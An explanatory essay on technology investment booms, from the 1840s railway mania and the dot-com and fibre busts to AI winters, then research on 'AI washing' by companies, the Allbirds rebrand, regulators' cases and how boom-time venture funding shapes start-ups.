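Railway share prices fell while construction continued. At the end of 1849, Charlotte Brontë wrote that her shares, first sold at £50, had once reached £120 and were now worth £20. Shareholders had already spent so much that finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it for none. As a result, Britain had nearly 7,000 miles of railway by 1851, although companies never built some of the lines Parliament had approved.

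The boom also affected where railways were built, because rivals raced to serve the same towns. One company took over a planned line to Harrogate that its promoters had expected to bring in £20,000 a year. The line cost four times the estimate and brought in £10,557. By then Harrogate had three railways, and the company's investigators blamed the revenue shortfall on competing routes.

Parliament might have stopped some of this duplication, but the boom produced more proposals than it could handle. Promoters were planning about 1,500 new railways in late 1845. Fewer than half were ready for the next session, but that was still more than twice as many as in the previous one. To save time, Parliament stopped requiring its committees to report on each line's expected traffic and profits.

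### The sum that investors could have done

Odlyzko argues that anyone could have used simple arithmetic and a few published figures to see that the new railways would disappoint their owners. Investors expected the industry to have between £200 million and £400 million of capital by about 1850. Paying a 10% dividend on that capital would require an annual profit of £20 million to £40 million. Even if running costs took only a third of revenue, an optimistic assumption, the railways would need £30 million to £60 million of revenue a year, compared with the £6 million they took in during 1845.

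Railway companies estimated demand by hiring "traffic takers", who counted the travellers and goods already moving along a route. Their rule in the 1830s was that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the stagecoaches it replaced, and the rule had worked very well. Odlyzko applies it to the whole country at once:

- The government taxed stagecoaches according to their capacity, so it had records of every licence. In 1834 the coaches could have carried passengers a total of 597 million miles.
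- Coaches ran about three-fifths full, which makes 358 million passenger-miles.
- Doubling that for railways gives about 717 million. At two old pence a mile, with 240 pence to the pound, passengers would pay just under £6 million a year.
- Freight earned 56% as much as passengers in 1845, which adds about £3 million.

Railways could therefore expect about £9 million a year, less than a third of what investors needed even on the lowest estimate. The traffic takers had forecast at least £24 million in total for the individual lines. They had probably counted many travellers several times, because their forecasts for rival planned lines included the same passengers.

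Railways took in £14.4 million in 1851, about 60% more than this method predicts. The traffic takers had assumed that the economy would stand still, but it grew, and freight brought in more than twice the predicted amount. A careful investor in 1846 would therefore have been right to sell but would have underestimated the market. That error is still much smaller than the gap between £9 million and £30 million. The statistician George Porter had published the coach figure in 1838, so investors could have known it.

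Many prominent people criticised the railway mania but failed to question whether the new lines would be profitable. *The Times* and *The Economist* warned that railways were draining money from the rest of the economy, and the businessman and MP James Morrison feared that they would earn monopoly profits. Odlyzko thinks these warnings may have encouraged people to buy railway shares. Warnings that AI will soon do most people's jobs may have a similar effect on investors today, since they also describe an extremely profitable product.

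Railway enthusiasts expected Britain to have a network of 20,000 to 30,000 miles by about 1851. It did eventually have 24,000 miles, but not until the early 1920s.

### Whether Britain needed a mania

Defenders of bubbles often cite the railways. For *Are bubbles good, actually?*, the columnist Tim Harford (2025) asked historians about that example. William Quinn, co-author of a history of financial bubbles, told him that the mania left Britain with a very inefficient rail network, which still causes problems. Much of Europe, by contrast, planned its railways centrally. Odlyzko called the 1830s boom a success for patient investors. He called the 1860s boom a disaster for investors and said it was debatable whether the public had gained more than they lost.

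Bubbles also attract fraud. George Hudson, known as the "railway king", controlled four of Britain's largest railway companies. He paid dividends out of new shareholders' money and had his companies buy his own shares for more than the market price.

Harford cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American companies kept only 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while the rest went to everyone else. If railways were at all similar, the public could have gained a great deal even from lines that ruined their shareholders.

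Britain also got its railways sooner. In 1850 it had about three times as many miles of line as France, where the state planned the main routes. Britain had started earlier and was richer, so the mania explains only part of the difference. Quinn's objection is stronger against the claim that investors choose good projects in a bubble than against the claim that a bubble gets railways built quickly, since even a badly planned line to Harrogate carried passengers.

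### Cables and internet companies

In the late 1990s, telecoms companies justified new long-distance fibre-optic cables by saying that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days. It had done so briefly in the middle of the decade, but by then it was doubling only about once a year, as Odlyzko, then at the telephone company AT&T, and a colleague showed at the time. Traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years, compared with almost 2,000-fold if it doubles every hundred days.

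Odlyzko puts the cost of America's long-distance fibre networks at around $100 billion. European phone companies spent a similar amount on licences to use radio frequencies for 3G mobile phones. The licence fees went to governments, so they did not fund any construction, and they left the companies with less to spend on the networks.

Lenders paid for much of the fibre, and the debts brought down many of its owners. Global Crossing, which had laid cables under the Atlantic and the Pacific, went bankrupt in January 2002. It had valued its assets at more than $22 billion, and a Singaporean company later bought control of it for $250 million. WorldCom went bankrupt that July after hiding billions of dollars of costs. Meanwhile, engineers had learned to send many colours of light down a single fibre, so existing cables could carry far more than their builders had planned.

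The fibre-optic cables laid during the telecom boom outlasted the companies that built them. Most of the fibre went unused for years, and new owners bought it cheaply and cut prices. By the time YouTube launched in 2005 and Netflix began streaming films in 2007, sending video had become affordable. Cheap long-distance capacity helped make these services possible, but viewers also needed fast connections at home.

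Venture capital funds and stock market investors paid for the dot-com websites. Investors were so keen that a company could lift its share price simply by adding ".com" to its name. Webvan built automated warehouses to deliver groceries, and Pets.com sold pet supplies, often below cost. Both had closed by the middle of 2001. Their customers liked the service but didn't pay enough to cover its cost. Shoppers now buy groceries and dog food online from other companies.

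But the boom also paid for products that a cautious investor would have refused. Around 2000, most of the industry considered web search a minor service, and Yahoo bought it from other companies. Investors still backed several search start-ups, including Google. Its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, had written in 1998 that advertising would bias a search engine against its users. They changed their minds, and advertising made Google one of the most profitable companies in the world.

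### The first AI winter

An **AI winter** is a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply. The first, in the 1970s, did not follow a stock market boom, because governments had paid for nearly all the research. The largest funder was the US Defense Department's research agency, now called DARPA, and Britain's Science Research Council also contributed.

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. His colleagues built programs that worked in small, artificial settings. The best known, SHRDLU, moved simulated blocks around a table in response to typed English commands.

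These methods mostly failed on larger problems because the number of possibilities grew too fast. A program that considers ten options at each step must check 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and ten billion to look ten ahead. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill made this criticism in a report for the Science Research Council, and Britain soon stopped funding AI research at all but a few universities. In the United States, Congress had already told the Defense Department to pay only for research with a clear military purpose. DARPA ended a large speech-recognition programme in 1976, even though one of its systems, Harpy, had met the target of understanding about 1,000 words.

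Much of the work survived the funding cuts, including the programming language Lisp. Harpy, a speech recognition program, saved time by dropping unlikely interpretations of a sentence early, and later speech and translation programs used the same method. The cuts also show that AI can lose funding without a speculative bubble, since government officials, who had no shares to sell, also lost patience when promised results took too long.

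### Expert systems

The next generation of AI companies promised something narrower with expert systems, which stored a specialist's knowledge as a long list of rules, such as "if the order includes a disk drive and the power supply is full, add another power supply". Another part of the program worked out which rules applied to each case. The rules limited the options, so the program did not need to search billions of possibilities.

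The most famous example, XCON, checked orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation and added any missing parts. By the mid-1980s Digital believed it was saving tens of millions of dollars a year. Other large companies set up AI departments, and venture capital funds backed software firms founded by university researchers. In 1982 Japan began a ten-year programme to build a new kind of computer for AI, and the United States and Britain responded with programmes of their own.

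The expert systems boom shaped its products in two ways. Most expert systems used Lisp, which ran slowly on ordinary machines, so companies such as Symbolics sold expensive computers designed to run it. Software firms mainly sold "shells", which were expert systems without rules. A shell could in principle serve any industry, so it gave investors the vast market they wanted. But the customer had to do the hardest work, which was interviewing experts, writing thousands of rules and updating them whenever the business changed.

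The specialized Lisp computers failed first. By 1987 ordinary workstations could run Lisp well for much less money, and buyers disappeared. Symbolics, which made them, went bankrupt in 1993. The programs lasted a little longer. In 1995 the business researcher T. Grandon Gill reported from a telephone survey that only about a third of early commercial expert systems were still thriving. Most of the rest had worked well enough, but users had not accepted them, their developers had left, or the company had changed its priorities. Companies therefore sometimes abandon AI products that work, which makes today's surveys of failed trials hard to interpret.

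Roman and Bertolotti (*Toward a new AI winter?*, 2026) write that the field depended on one narrow approach and a few firms and laboratories, so its parts failed together.

After the crash, the AI label put customers and funders off. Neuron Data, which had sold tools for building expert systems, became Blaze Software and sold much the same idea to banks as "business rules". Many researchers described their work as machine learning, informatics or knowledge-based systems instead. A 1999 MIT thesis about AI start-ups is titled *If it works, it's not AI*. Companies were selling AI as ordinary software, the reverse of AI washing. This renaming makes the boom look more wasteful than it was, because lenders and insurers kept using such rules under other names to approve loans and price insurance.

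### A test for technology bubbles

These four cases are famous because something went wrong, and studying only famous crashes makes it look as if every exciting technology ends in one. In *Bubbles and Crashes* (2019), the business professors Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch tried to avoid this mistake by studying 58 technologies, including many that never had a bubble. Insulin, for example, transformed the treatment of children with diabetes without a burst of speculation.

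Goldfarb and Kirsch count a rise and sharp fall in prices as a bubble only if investors were fooled. In 1879 the company that owned the telephone patents could get only $50 for shares with a face value of $100. Within months it sold some for $600 because it had settled a dispute with its most dangerous rival. Buyers may have overpaid, but they had a good reason to pay more than before. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America are a clearer case of a bubble. They rose from $43 in 1926 to $568 in 1929, then fell to $15 by 1932.

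Robert H. Smith School of Business' *New Book Identifies Four-Factor Model for Predicting Next Crash* (2019) lists four conditions that make a bubble more likely:

- **Uncertainty.** The invention may work, but nobody knows how to make money from it, so investors have to guess.
- **A persuasive story.** A dramatic event and the press coverage that follows lead many investors to make the same guess.
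- **Pure plays.** These are companies that depend almost entirely on the new technology, so buying their shares is a direct bet on the story.
- **Inexperienced investors.** They are more likely to buy when they use the technology themselves, even if they cannot say how it will earn a profit.

Goldfarb and Kirsch then tried the test on 30 more recent technologies. Their school says the conditions helped identify speculation in every case. But their book also discusses technologies that met the conditions and had no bubble, so a high score is a warning sign but doesn't mean a bubble will form.

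In late 2025 Goldfarb rated AI 8 on a bubble-risk scale from 0 to 8. The closest historical matches were aviation and broadcast radio, whose shares crashed in 1929. Both became enormous industries, so the score is weak evidence about whether AI will be useful.

In *bubbel trubbel*, the economist Paul Krugman (2026) doubts that AI meets one of the four conditions, wide participation by individual investors. He remembers bars in the late 1990s showing financial news instead of sport and sees no such craze today, when established companies do most of the spending. A week after that conversation, Anthropic set aside up to a fifth of its IPO for individual investors. The IPO also gave the public a very large pure-play AI company to invest in, which it had lacked when Goldfarb scored AI. Both conditions are therefore easier to meet now than in 2025.

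The economist Jason Furman told Krugman that he no longer trusts his own judgement of bubbles because he decided in April 2017 that Tesla was one, and its shares have since risen by about 2,000%. Goldfarb and Kirsch also discussed Tesla in a chapter on recent and future bubbles.

William Gildea examined nearly 800 technologies over three centuries and found about 200 booms that needed heavy construction (Warren and Gildea, 2026, *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*). Three in four of those booms ended in a bust, in which share prices fell by a median of 58% within three years of their peak.

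Warren and Gildea see two of the features of earlier booms in AI, pure-play companies and a great deal of outside money, much of it borrowed. But earlier builders expanded faster than paying demand, which AI companies have not done so far. Warren and Gildea estimate that AI infrastructure revenue is 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service. Revenue would have to grow by 64% a year to cover the data centres that companies have committed to for the next two years. The three largest cloud businesses grew by a little over half in the past year, though their AI business alone is probably growing faster.

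### A model in which investment causes the bust

Historical comparisons do not explain why booms collapse. Roman and Bertolotti offer a mathematical explanation that needs no foolish investors. Their model follows the supply of a product, the demand for it and the money invested in it:

change in supply = b × investment − d × supply

change in demand = r × demand × (1 − demand / market size) − α × supply × demand

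change in investment = α × supply × demand − c × investment

The last part of the demand equation is sales, which use up demand. Demand then slowly recovers towards the size of the market. Sales also attract investment, which later adds to supply. The number α sets how strongly supply and demand turn into sales and new investment, and b, c, d and r set the speed of the other changes.

Suppose the market size is 100, demand is 50 and supply is 10. With α at 0.005, sales in the next period are 0.005 × 10 × 50 = 2.5. With the paper's value of 0.01 for r, demand recovers by only 0.25 in the same period. Demand therefore falls while sales add 2.5 to investment, so supply can keep growing after many customers have gone. Eventually investment runs out, supply shrinks, demand recovers and the cycle starts again.

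With the paper's other settings, the market settles down if α is between 0.001 and about 0.005. Above that range, it swings between boom and bust forever. The full model links ten technologies, and each enlarges its neighbours' markets. When growth spreads quickly between them, booms and busts begin even at an α of 0.001. They tend to get larger each time until demand falls to zero.

In the model, investment follows current sales, so there are no share prices, lenders or expectations, and nobody speculates. All the technologies behave identically. Roman and Bertolotti chose the model's numbers to illustrate its behaviour rather than estimating them from data. Their main evidence is that the simulated swings look like the swings in trading of NFTs (digital collectibles) between 2017 and 2021.

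The same α also controls how fast supply satisfies demand and how much investment follows. Raising it makes companies better at selling as well as more willing to invest, so the bust in the model cannot be attributed to investment alone. Roman and Bertolotti also recommend spreading innovations more widely between technologies, although faster spreading is one cause of a crash in their full model. They describe a new AI winter as plausible rather than inevitable, and the model does not support a stronger claim.

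### How AI differs from the earlier booms

Railway lines and fibre were still useful after years with few customers, but most AI chips would not be. Data-centre buildings and power supplies will last longer than the chips. Models that anyone can download would also remain available if the company that made them closed, although better models would soon replace them.

AI data centres also have different investors from the railways. Private individuals paid for the railways and lost their savings when the lines failed. Profitable technology companies paid for most of the early AI data centres and can absorb large losses, though that difference is shrinking as they borrow more. Quinn thinks the 1840s railway crash did limited damage because banks had stayed out of the boom. Banks, insurers and pension funds hold much of the debt for AI, which makes the AI boom more like the telecoms boom in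 this respect.

Odlyzko's method gives a less gloomy result for AI than for railways. Railway investors implicitly expected revenue of up to £60 million a year, more than a tenth of the British economy. By the earlier arithmetic, the four largest AI spenders need about $268 billion of extra revenue a year to justify their spending in 2026, or about 0.2% of the world's output. If they spent a trillion dollars every year and their equipment lasted five years, they would need about 1.5%. Companies could fail to earn that much, but it isn't obviously impossible.

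That does not prove the customers exist. Stagecoach licences gave a good estimate of how many people would pay for a train, and there is no equivalent record for AI. Harford reports that Odlyzko dislikes the comparison with railways for a similar reason. Odlyzko says people at least understood what a railway was for, whereas with generative AI "we are losing contact with reality".

The railway mistake of treating growth in use as growth in revenue could easily happen again. Promoters in the 1840s pointed to rising passenger numbers, but many of those passengers had previously walked and now paid very low fares, so revenue, which determined dividends, grew much more slowly. AI companies often report how many people use their chatbots and how many tokens their models process, but many of those people pay nothing.

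AI shares were already falling in November 2026. An index of American chip companies lost 12.25% on 5 November and stood more than a third below its June peak, according to *Dead Load* (Rastogi, 2026). In *Pop! Goes the Bubble* (2026), Krugman points out that internet shares also fell in stages after 2000, with a pause after the first drop. He thinks investors have valued the big AI companies as future Microsofts when some may turn out to be future WorldComs.

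Construction would continue for a while after AI shares fell. Railway spending peaked in 1847, about two years after the wildest speculation. AI companies may be able to stop sooner because they can still cancel orders for chips that have not arrived. But the owner of a half-built data centre would face the same choice as the railway shareholders. Suppose it has spent $60 million of a planned $100 million, and the finished building will be worth only $50 million. It would lose $60 million by stopping but $50 million by finishing, so it will finish the building and add to the glut.

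## Do investors reward AI work or the AI label?

Critics of the AI boom suspect that mentioning AI now raises a company's share price as easily as adding ".com" to its name did in the 1990s, so that companies gain more from talking about AI than from building with it. Economists have tested this by comparing what companies say about AI with what they do, then tracking their share prices.

### Degrees of AI washing

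The mildest way to exaggerate the use of AI is to rename an old feature. Suppose an employee at an online shop once wrote a rule that suggests batteries to anyone who buys a torch. If the shop starts calling this "AI recommendations", its customers get the same suggestions as before. The new name isn't clearly false, since the expert systems of the 1980s were made of such rules and their makers called them AI.

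A company goes further when it exaggerates how well its real AI works, or announces AI projects that it never staffs. The most serious misleading claim is that a machine does a job when hidden workers are doing it. This is also the easiest to prove, because investigators can find out who did the work. Statistical studies mostly catch the companies in between, which promise AI to their shareholders and then do little about it.

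Some companies exaggerate their AI investments, while others understate them to keep rivals from finding out. *Caught up in the AI rat race* ranks companies against their peers on both reported and actual AI investment. It counts a company as "AI washing" if it ranks near the top for reported investment and near the bottom for actual investment. It finds that companies do this more when their rivals' technology puts them under pressure, especially if they have a lot to gain from a higher share price. Some may therefore exaggerate because they have fallen behind.

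### What a dot-com name was worth

In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau studied 95 companies that took internet-style names between June 1998 and July 1999. They measured each share's abnormal return, the part of its gain or loss that the market's overall movement does not explain. If a share rises 20% in a week when the market rises 3%, its abnormal return is about 17%.

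*Name Changes*, Rau's summary of the research, reports that companies switching to internet-related names earned cumulative abnormal returns of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. The gains were about as large for companies with no internet business as for companies that did all their business online.

A name change can give investors real news, such as a company's plan to start selling online. But shares also jumped when companies that already did all their business online added ".com", which told investors nothing new. These gains did not fade afterwards, though the sample ended well before internet shares crashed in 2000.

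After the crash, companies began to remove ".com" from their names, and investors rewarded that too. *Managerial actions in response to a market downturn* (Cooper, Khorana and colleagues, 2005) found abnormal returns of about 64% over the sixty days around such an announcement. That result is less striking than the first, because a lot can happen to a company in sixty days, and one that drops an internet name may also be closing an unprofitable website.

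Labels can bring in new money as well as raise prices. Cooper, Rau and Huseyin Gulen studied mutual funds, which pool savers' money to buy shares, and found that many renamed themselves after a style of investing that had recently done well. These funds attracted about 30% more money over the following year than would otherwise have been expected, although their performance did not improve.

### Talk and hiring at American companies

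Boyuan Li, a finance researcher at the University of Florida, looked for the same pattern in AI. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) covers 721 listed American companies between 2016 and mid-2024. Li wanted to know whether businesses such as manufacturers and retailers do what they say about AI, so the sample excludes technology companies. It also excludes companies with fewer than 100 employee profiles and those that never mentioned AI.

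Li compares companies' AI "talk" with their "walk", meaning their AI work. To measure talk, Li used the prepared remarks from earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results to investors. Because the vocabulary changes quickly ("generative AI" hardly appeared before 2023), Li used software to find the 100 terms that managers used most like "AI" in each year. Li then used ChatGPT to classify the passages containing these terms, including by whether the company was investing in AI and whether it was doing so itself or through a supplier. Li kept only passages about the company's own AI work.

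The talk score counts AI terms per hundred words and gives more weight to the terms closest to "AI". If a manager speaks 5,000 words and says "AI" six times (weight 1) and "machine learning" five times (weight 0.8), the score is (6 + 4) / 5,000 × 100 = 0.2.

The work score, which comes from employees' online résumés, is the number of current jobs whose descriptions contain AI terms, as a percentage of all jobs with descriptions in the previous quarter. A company with three such jobs out of 600 scores 0.5. Li checked the scores against patents and found that companies with more AI jobs later filed more AI patents, and more valuable ones, while companies that talked more about AI did not.

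Companies that talk a lot about AI tend to employ more AI specialists, since large, rich companies do both. This pattern is weak evidence of whether managers keep their word, so Li also compared each company with itself over time. When a company talked about AI more than usual, it did not hire more AI staff over the next two years, though before 2019 it usually had.

In the newer version of Li's study, a conference poster, a rise of one standard deviation in AI talk brings an abnormal return of 0.2% in the three days around an earnings call. A standard deviation is roughly the typical gap between a company and the average. The same rise in AI hiring brings no abnormal return in those three days. Within a year, the gain from talk has turned into a loss of 1.9%, while the extra hiring is followed by a gain of 9.3%.

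A $5 billion company that talks about AI gains about $10 million in value in three days and later loses about $95 million. A chief executive who owned $50 million of its shares would be $100,000 richer after the call, but $4.65 million richer a year after hiring AI specialists. If hiring caused that 9.3% gain, even a slightly patient chief executive would hire. The gain may have other causes, though. Successful companies can afford AI specialists, and investors became more enthusiastic about AI during these years, so some of the reward for real work may be speculative.

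Companies have a stronger incentive to talk about AI when they are about to sell new shares. On calls in the week before such a sale, managers talked much more about AI without hiring more, and investors rewarded the talk about seven times as much as at other times. If the usual reward is a 0.2% rise in the share price, the reward before a sale would be about 1.4%. A company selling $200 million of shares would then raise an extra $2.8 million, and it would keep the money after the share price fell back.

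Managers' own pay matters too. Li ranked chief executives by how much their wealth changes when their company's share price moves by 1%. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, companies run by the top fifth increased their AI talk by about 0.9 standard deviations more than companies run by the bottom fifth, but hiring hardly differed between the two groups.

The two versions of Li's study differ on how long investors reward companies for talking about AI. The July 2025 version counts talk about AI work already under way and finds that the gains last up to a year, although the estimates become less certain with time. Only companies that talked and then hired nobody for AI over the next four quarters did worse later. The newer version counts talk about plans, which are easier to invent, and finds that the gain generally disappears. *Speculation in the Age of AI* uses a different measure and finds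 that investors overvalue AI-washing companies for about three quarters. All three results fit a short reward for empty talk, followed by a loss.

Professional investors are harder to mislead about AI. Li used ChatGPT to identify 98 funds that specialise in AI companies, and found that they bought more shares in companies with more AI staff. They also bought slightly more when a company had only talked about AI, unless it then hired no AI staff. Other funds showed the same pattern, but more weakly.

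Résumés miss some AI work, such as when a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a supplier or an insurer's existing staff learn to use a chatbot. Li tried to allow for this by ignoring talk about outside suppliers, but a manager who says "we are investing in AI" may not mention the supplier. Renting AI became much easier for companies after 2019, which is also when their talk about AI stopped predicting hiring. Some apparent AI washing may therefore come from companies that gave up building their own AI. Many résumés, particularly recent ones, also lack job descriptions, and employees have their own reasons to mention AI.

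### Chinese companies

Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, applied a similar test to about 2,300 companies listed in mainland China between 2018 and mid-2025. They too excluded technology companies, along with banks and other financial firms. Their talk score is based on AI terms in financial reports and investor presentations, plus a penalty for exaggeration. An AI model sets the penalty by comparing the pictures with the text. The penalty is near zero for a diagram of an actual system or a chart of measured accuracy, and near the maximum, which doubles the score, for stock images next to grand claims. On 500 documents, the model's ratings mostly matched those of human readers.

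Wen and Guo measured a company's AI work by combining its invention patents, its spending on software and data, and the share of its payroll that goes to technical staff. These are better measures of research in general than of AI in particular, so a company could score well without doing any AI.

Wen and Guo count a company as AI washing in a given quarter if its talk is in the top 30% of its industry and its investment over the following year is in the bottom half. This rule flagged 12.4% of cases, but it would flag 15% (30% × 50%) if talk and investment were unrelated. The 12.4% therefore comes mostly from the cutoffs they chose and cannot show how common AI washing is.

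Their price results are more useful. A one-standard-deviation increase in AI talk brought an abnormal return of about 1.3% in the days around an earnings announcement, roughly six times Li's figure. The gain had disappeared after 180 days. For companies flagged as washing, the same increase was associated with a loss of about 7%. Part of that loss may have been unrelated to AI, because the flag depends on what companies invested afterwards. A company whose business turned bad would have cut its investment and seen its shares fall, whatever it had said about AI.

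As in America, investors with long horizons, such as China's social security funds, sold shares in these companies, while short-term investors bought. Companies that struggled to raise money were the most likely to talk about AI instead of investing. When they talked about it more than usual, they later invested slightly less.

Wen and Guo also followed companies that had already combined heavy AI talk with low investment before ChatGPT. After its release, these companies talked about AI even more and invested less, relative to others in their industries. Companies picked for being extreme usually move back towards the average, so a widening gap is better evidence of AI washing than a single high score. Many of the same companies had earlier promoted blockchain (the technology behind cryptocurrencies) and the metaverse, and Wen and Guo found no sign that they had built a business in either.

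The most worrying finding is that in industries where average AI talk was one unit higher, companies applied for about 12% fewer invention patents a year later and about 16% fewer two years later. Wen and Guo think that investors' money and skilled staff move to the companies that talk best, leaving less for those doing research. That is plausible, but the figures overstate the likely effect because one unit is the typical gap between individual companies, and an industry's average rarely moves that far. If it rose by a fifth of a unit, the same estimates would imply about 2.5% fewer applications after one year and 3% fewer after two. Companies in industries with few good research ideas may also talk more about AI to make up for it.

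### A shoe company turns to AI

Some reactions are much larger than the averages, which are a fraction of a per cent. Allbirds, which made wool trainers popular with venture capitalists, had a stock market value of about $4 billion in 2021. By early 2026 it had closed its full-price American shops. It agreed to sell its shoe business for $39 million, about 1% of its peak value, according to Fortune (2026). About two weeks later, on 15 April, it announced that it would rent out AI chips and call itself NewBird AI.

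Allbirds shares closed at $16.99, up from $2.49 the day before, after the shoe company rebranded itself around AI computing, as Footwear Magazine reports in *Allbirds Stock Jumped 582% in One Day After Rebranding Itself*. The announcement added roughly $120 million to the value of a company that had been worth about $21 million. Allbirds had no experience with AI computing, as Wahba (2026) points out in *From wool sneakers to GPUs*. In *AIbirds Was Sitting Right There*, Dellinger (2026) recalls the precedent of an iced-tea company whose shares rose almost 400% after it added "Blockchain" to its name.

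Most of the gain disappeared within weeks. In June the company changed its name again, to Smartbird, and hired Nadia Carlsten, who had run the Danish centre that launched the country's first AI supercomputer. Its shares rose by more than 50% on the morning of the announcement before falling back, according to *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026), although the company still had no data centres or customers.

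Allbirds was not obviously AI washing, because it announced a plan and never said that it already had an AI business. Investors can't have been valuing its AI work, since it had done none. The plan came with $50 million of financing, which an investor would lend through convertible notes (Quartz, 2026), but the company's value rose by more than twice that amount, so investors weren't simply responding to the money.

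Allbirds is still an extreme case. The companies in Li's study also told investors about AI, but most were established businesses that mentioned it among many other things. Allbirds was tiny and had sold off its only product, so the AI plan was nearly all that a buyer of its shares was paying for.

### What regulators punish

Regulators cannot prove a claim as vague as "We are investing in AI" false, so most cases concern specific claims. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced settlements with two investment advisers. Delphia had told clients that its AI used their data to choose investments, but the SEC found that the firm lacked the capabilities it claimed. Global Predictions had called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser, which the SEC said was false. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000. Neither firm admitted or denied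 the findings.

The start-up Nate said its app could buy anything from any online shop with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the purchases. In April 2025 federal prosecutors and the SEC accused him of fraud. Prosecutors alleged that AI had handled effectively none of the purchases and that workers in the Philippines had made them by hand.

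Investors care whether people or software do the work because that affects how much it costs a company to grow. If a worker earns $3 an hour and completes ten purchases in that time, each purchase costs 30 cents in labor. A million purchases a month would cost $300,000, and ten million would cost $3 million. Software that did the same job would cost little more for ten million purchases than for one million. The two companies would be very different investments, even if shoppers noticed no difference.

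The SEC brought a milder case in January 2025 against Presto Automation, which sold a voice system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had suggested that the system removed the need for staff to take orders, but people still had to help with most orders. The SEC did not fine Presto.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers rather than investors, so its cases are about products. In September 2024 it announced five cases, including one against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" subscription. According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether its service was as good as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. In April 2025 the FTC acted against Workado, which advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In testing, the tool was 53% accurate on general writing, barely better than chance.

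Fines of this size are unlikely to discourage many companies. If regulators caught one exaggerating company in fifty and fined it as much as Delphia, the expected fine would be $4,500, while talking up AI before a share sale was worth $2.8 million in the earlier example. Criminal charges and shareholders' lawsuits can cost far more, but prosecutors need a claim they can prove false, and a careful manager can avoid making one. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating AI Washing* (2026) surveys legal scholars' proposals and concludes that it is still unclear how securities law should adapt without discouraging innovation.

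### Whether a label changes the product

At most of the companies in these studies, talking about AI probably changed little besides how the company described itself. The companies Li studied did not hire to match their talk, and the Chinese companies that once promoted the metaverse built nothing for it. But none of these studies measures products directly. Li counts employees, and Wen and Guo count patents and spending, so a company that improved its software with AI from a supplier could look the same as one that only renamed its software.

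An AI label can bring in money that later changes what a company builds. In May 2026 Smartbird told investors that it might not survive. It withdrew the warning in August, according to a company filing quoted on Equibles' page about Smartbird's debt. By then it had been paid for its shoe business, cut costs, borrowed through the convertible notes and sold new shares on the stock market. The shares must have been easier to sell after April. If Smartbird now builds a data centre, the announcement will have come before the product. That would match what critics say about promises and fundraising, though a data centre that customers use would still be a real product.

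Start-ups have an even stronger reason to use the label early. A private company's shares rarely change hands between funding rounds, so the price won't fall to correct an exaggerated claim until the company next needs money. By then it may have used the first round to build what it had claimed to have. Prosecutors accept that Nate bought AI technology and hired people to develop it, so its founder seems to have hoped for something like this, but the technology never worked well enough.

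Some companies change their service to fit the AI story, which can make it worse for customers. Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, replaced customer-service staff with AI. According to an article in Law360, its chief executive had acknowledged by mid-2025 that it had "gone too far", because service had got worse and customers trusted it less. Klarna began to rehire some people. It may have cared more about cutting costs than about having an impressive story, but the two motives are hard to separate in a company preparing to go public. Its shares began trading in September 2025 and closed their first day up about 15%, while the chief executive was still promising a workforce of under 2,000 by 2030. Shareholders sued Klarna that December over its expected loan losses, so their case will not settle whether it oversold its AI.

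## Which AI products get funded and which get dropped

Adding AI to a company's description costs almost nothing, but most start-ups cannot build a product until an investor pays. If investors' enthusiasm affects which products start-ups build, those that raise their first money in a boom should differ from those that raise it in quieter years. Economists have tested this for earlier booms. Sora, an app that OpenAI launched with great excitement and within six months decided to close, is a detailed case from the present boom.

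### Start-ups funded in busy and quiet years

In *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013) followed 12,285 American start-ups that received their first early-stage funding between 1985 and 2004, and recorded their outcomes as of the end of 2010. They split the twenty years into three periods and counted a quarter as busy if investors funded more new companies in it than in the typical quarter of its period. Investors funded an average of 213 new companies in busy quarters and 95 in quiet ones.

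| | First funded in a busy quarter | First funded in a quiet quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Failed outright | 32% | 18% |
| Went public | 10% | 13% |
| Average value at IPO | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in the three years after first funding | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| Later citations per patent | 8.4 | 5.5 |

The last three rows cover only companies that went public.

The failure rates alone don't show that investors get careless in a boom, because risky companies also fail more often than safe ones. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf therefore looked at the successes. If investors had simply picked worse companies, even the ones that went public should have been worth less than usual. The table instead shows more failures and bigger successes, which is what we would expect if investors had picked riskier companies.

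Venture capitalists can probably judge how risky a start-up is, even though they are bad at telling which ones will succeed. A partner at Bessemer Ventures had the chance to meet Google's founders while they were renting a friend's garage, and joked about how to leave the house without walking past them. Sequoia Capital invested $12.5 million in Google in 1999 and sold its stake for $4 billion.

The bigger successes roughly made up for the extra failures. Multiplying the share of companies that went public by their average value gives about $38 million for each start-up funded in a busy quarter, 45% more than the $26 million for each one funded in a quiet quarter. Investors also put 37% more into the average first round in busy quarters, so each dollar of first-round money led to about the same value at IPO. This comparison ignores later rounds and companies that were acquired before they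 could go public.

Stock prices might also have been generally higher when the busy-quarter companies went public. To allow for this, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared companies that had their IPOs in the same year, and adjusted for industry, age, revenue and money raised. A start-up funded in a busy quarter (busier than 75% of quarters) was still worth $54 million more at IPO than one funded in a quiet quarter (busier than only 25%). Its chance of failure was 35%, compared with 20%. Both patterns held when they left out start-ups funded during the internet boom of 1998 to 2000.

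Most of the difference between busy and quiet quarters remained when Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's choices across the two, so a change in who invests during a boom does not explain most of it. The most experienced investors changed the most and had the biggest successes. Less experienced investors had the extra failures without larger successes to offset them.

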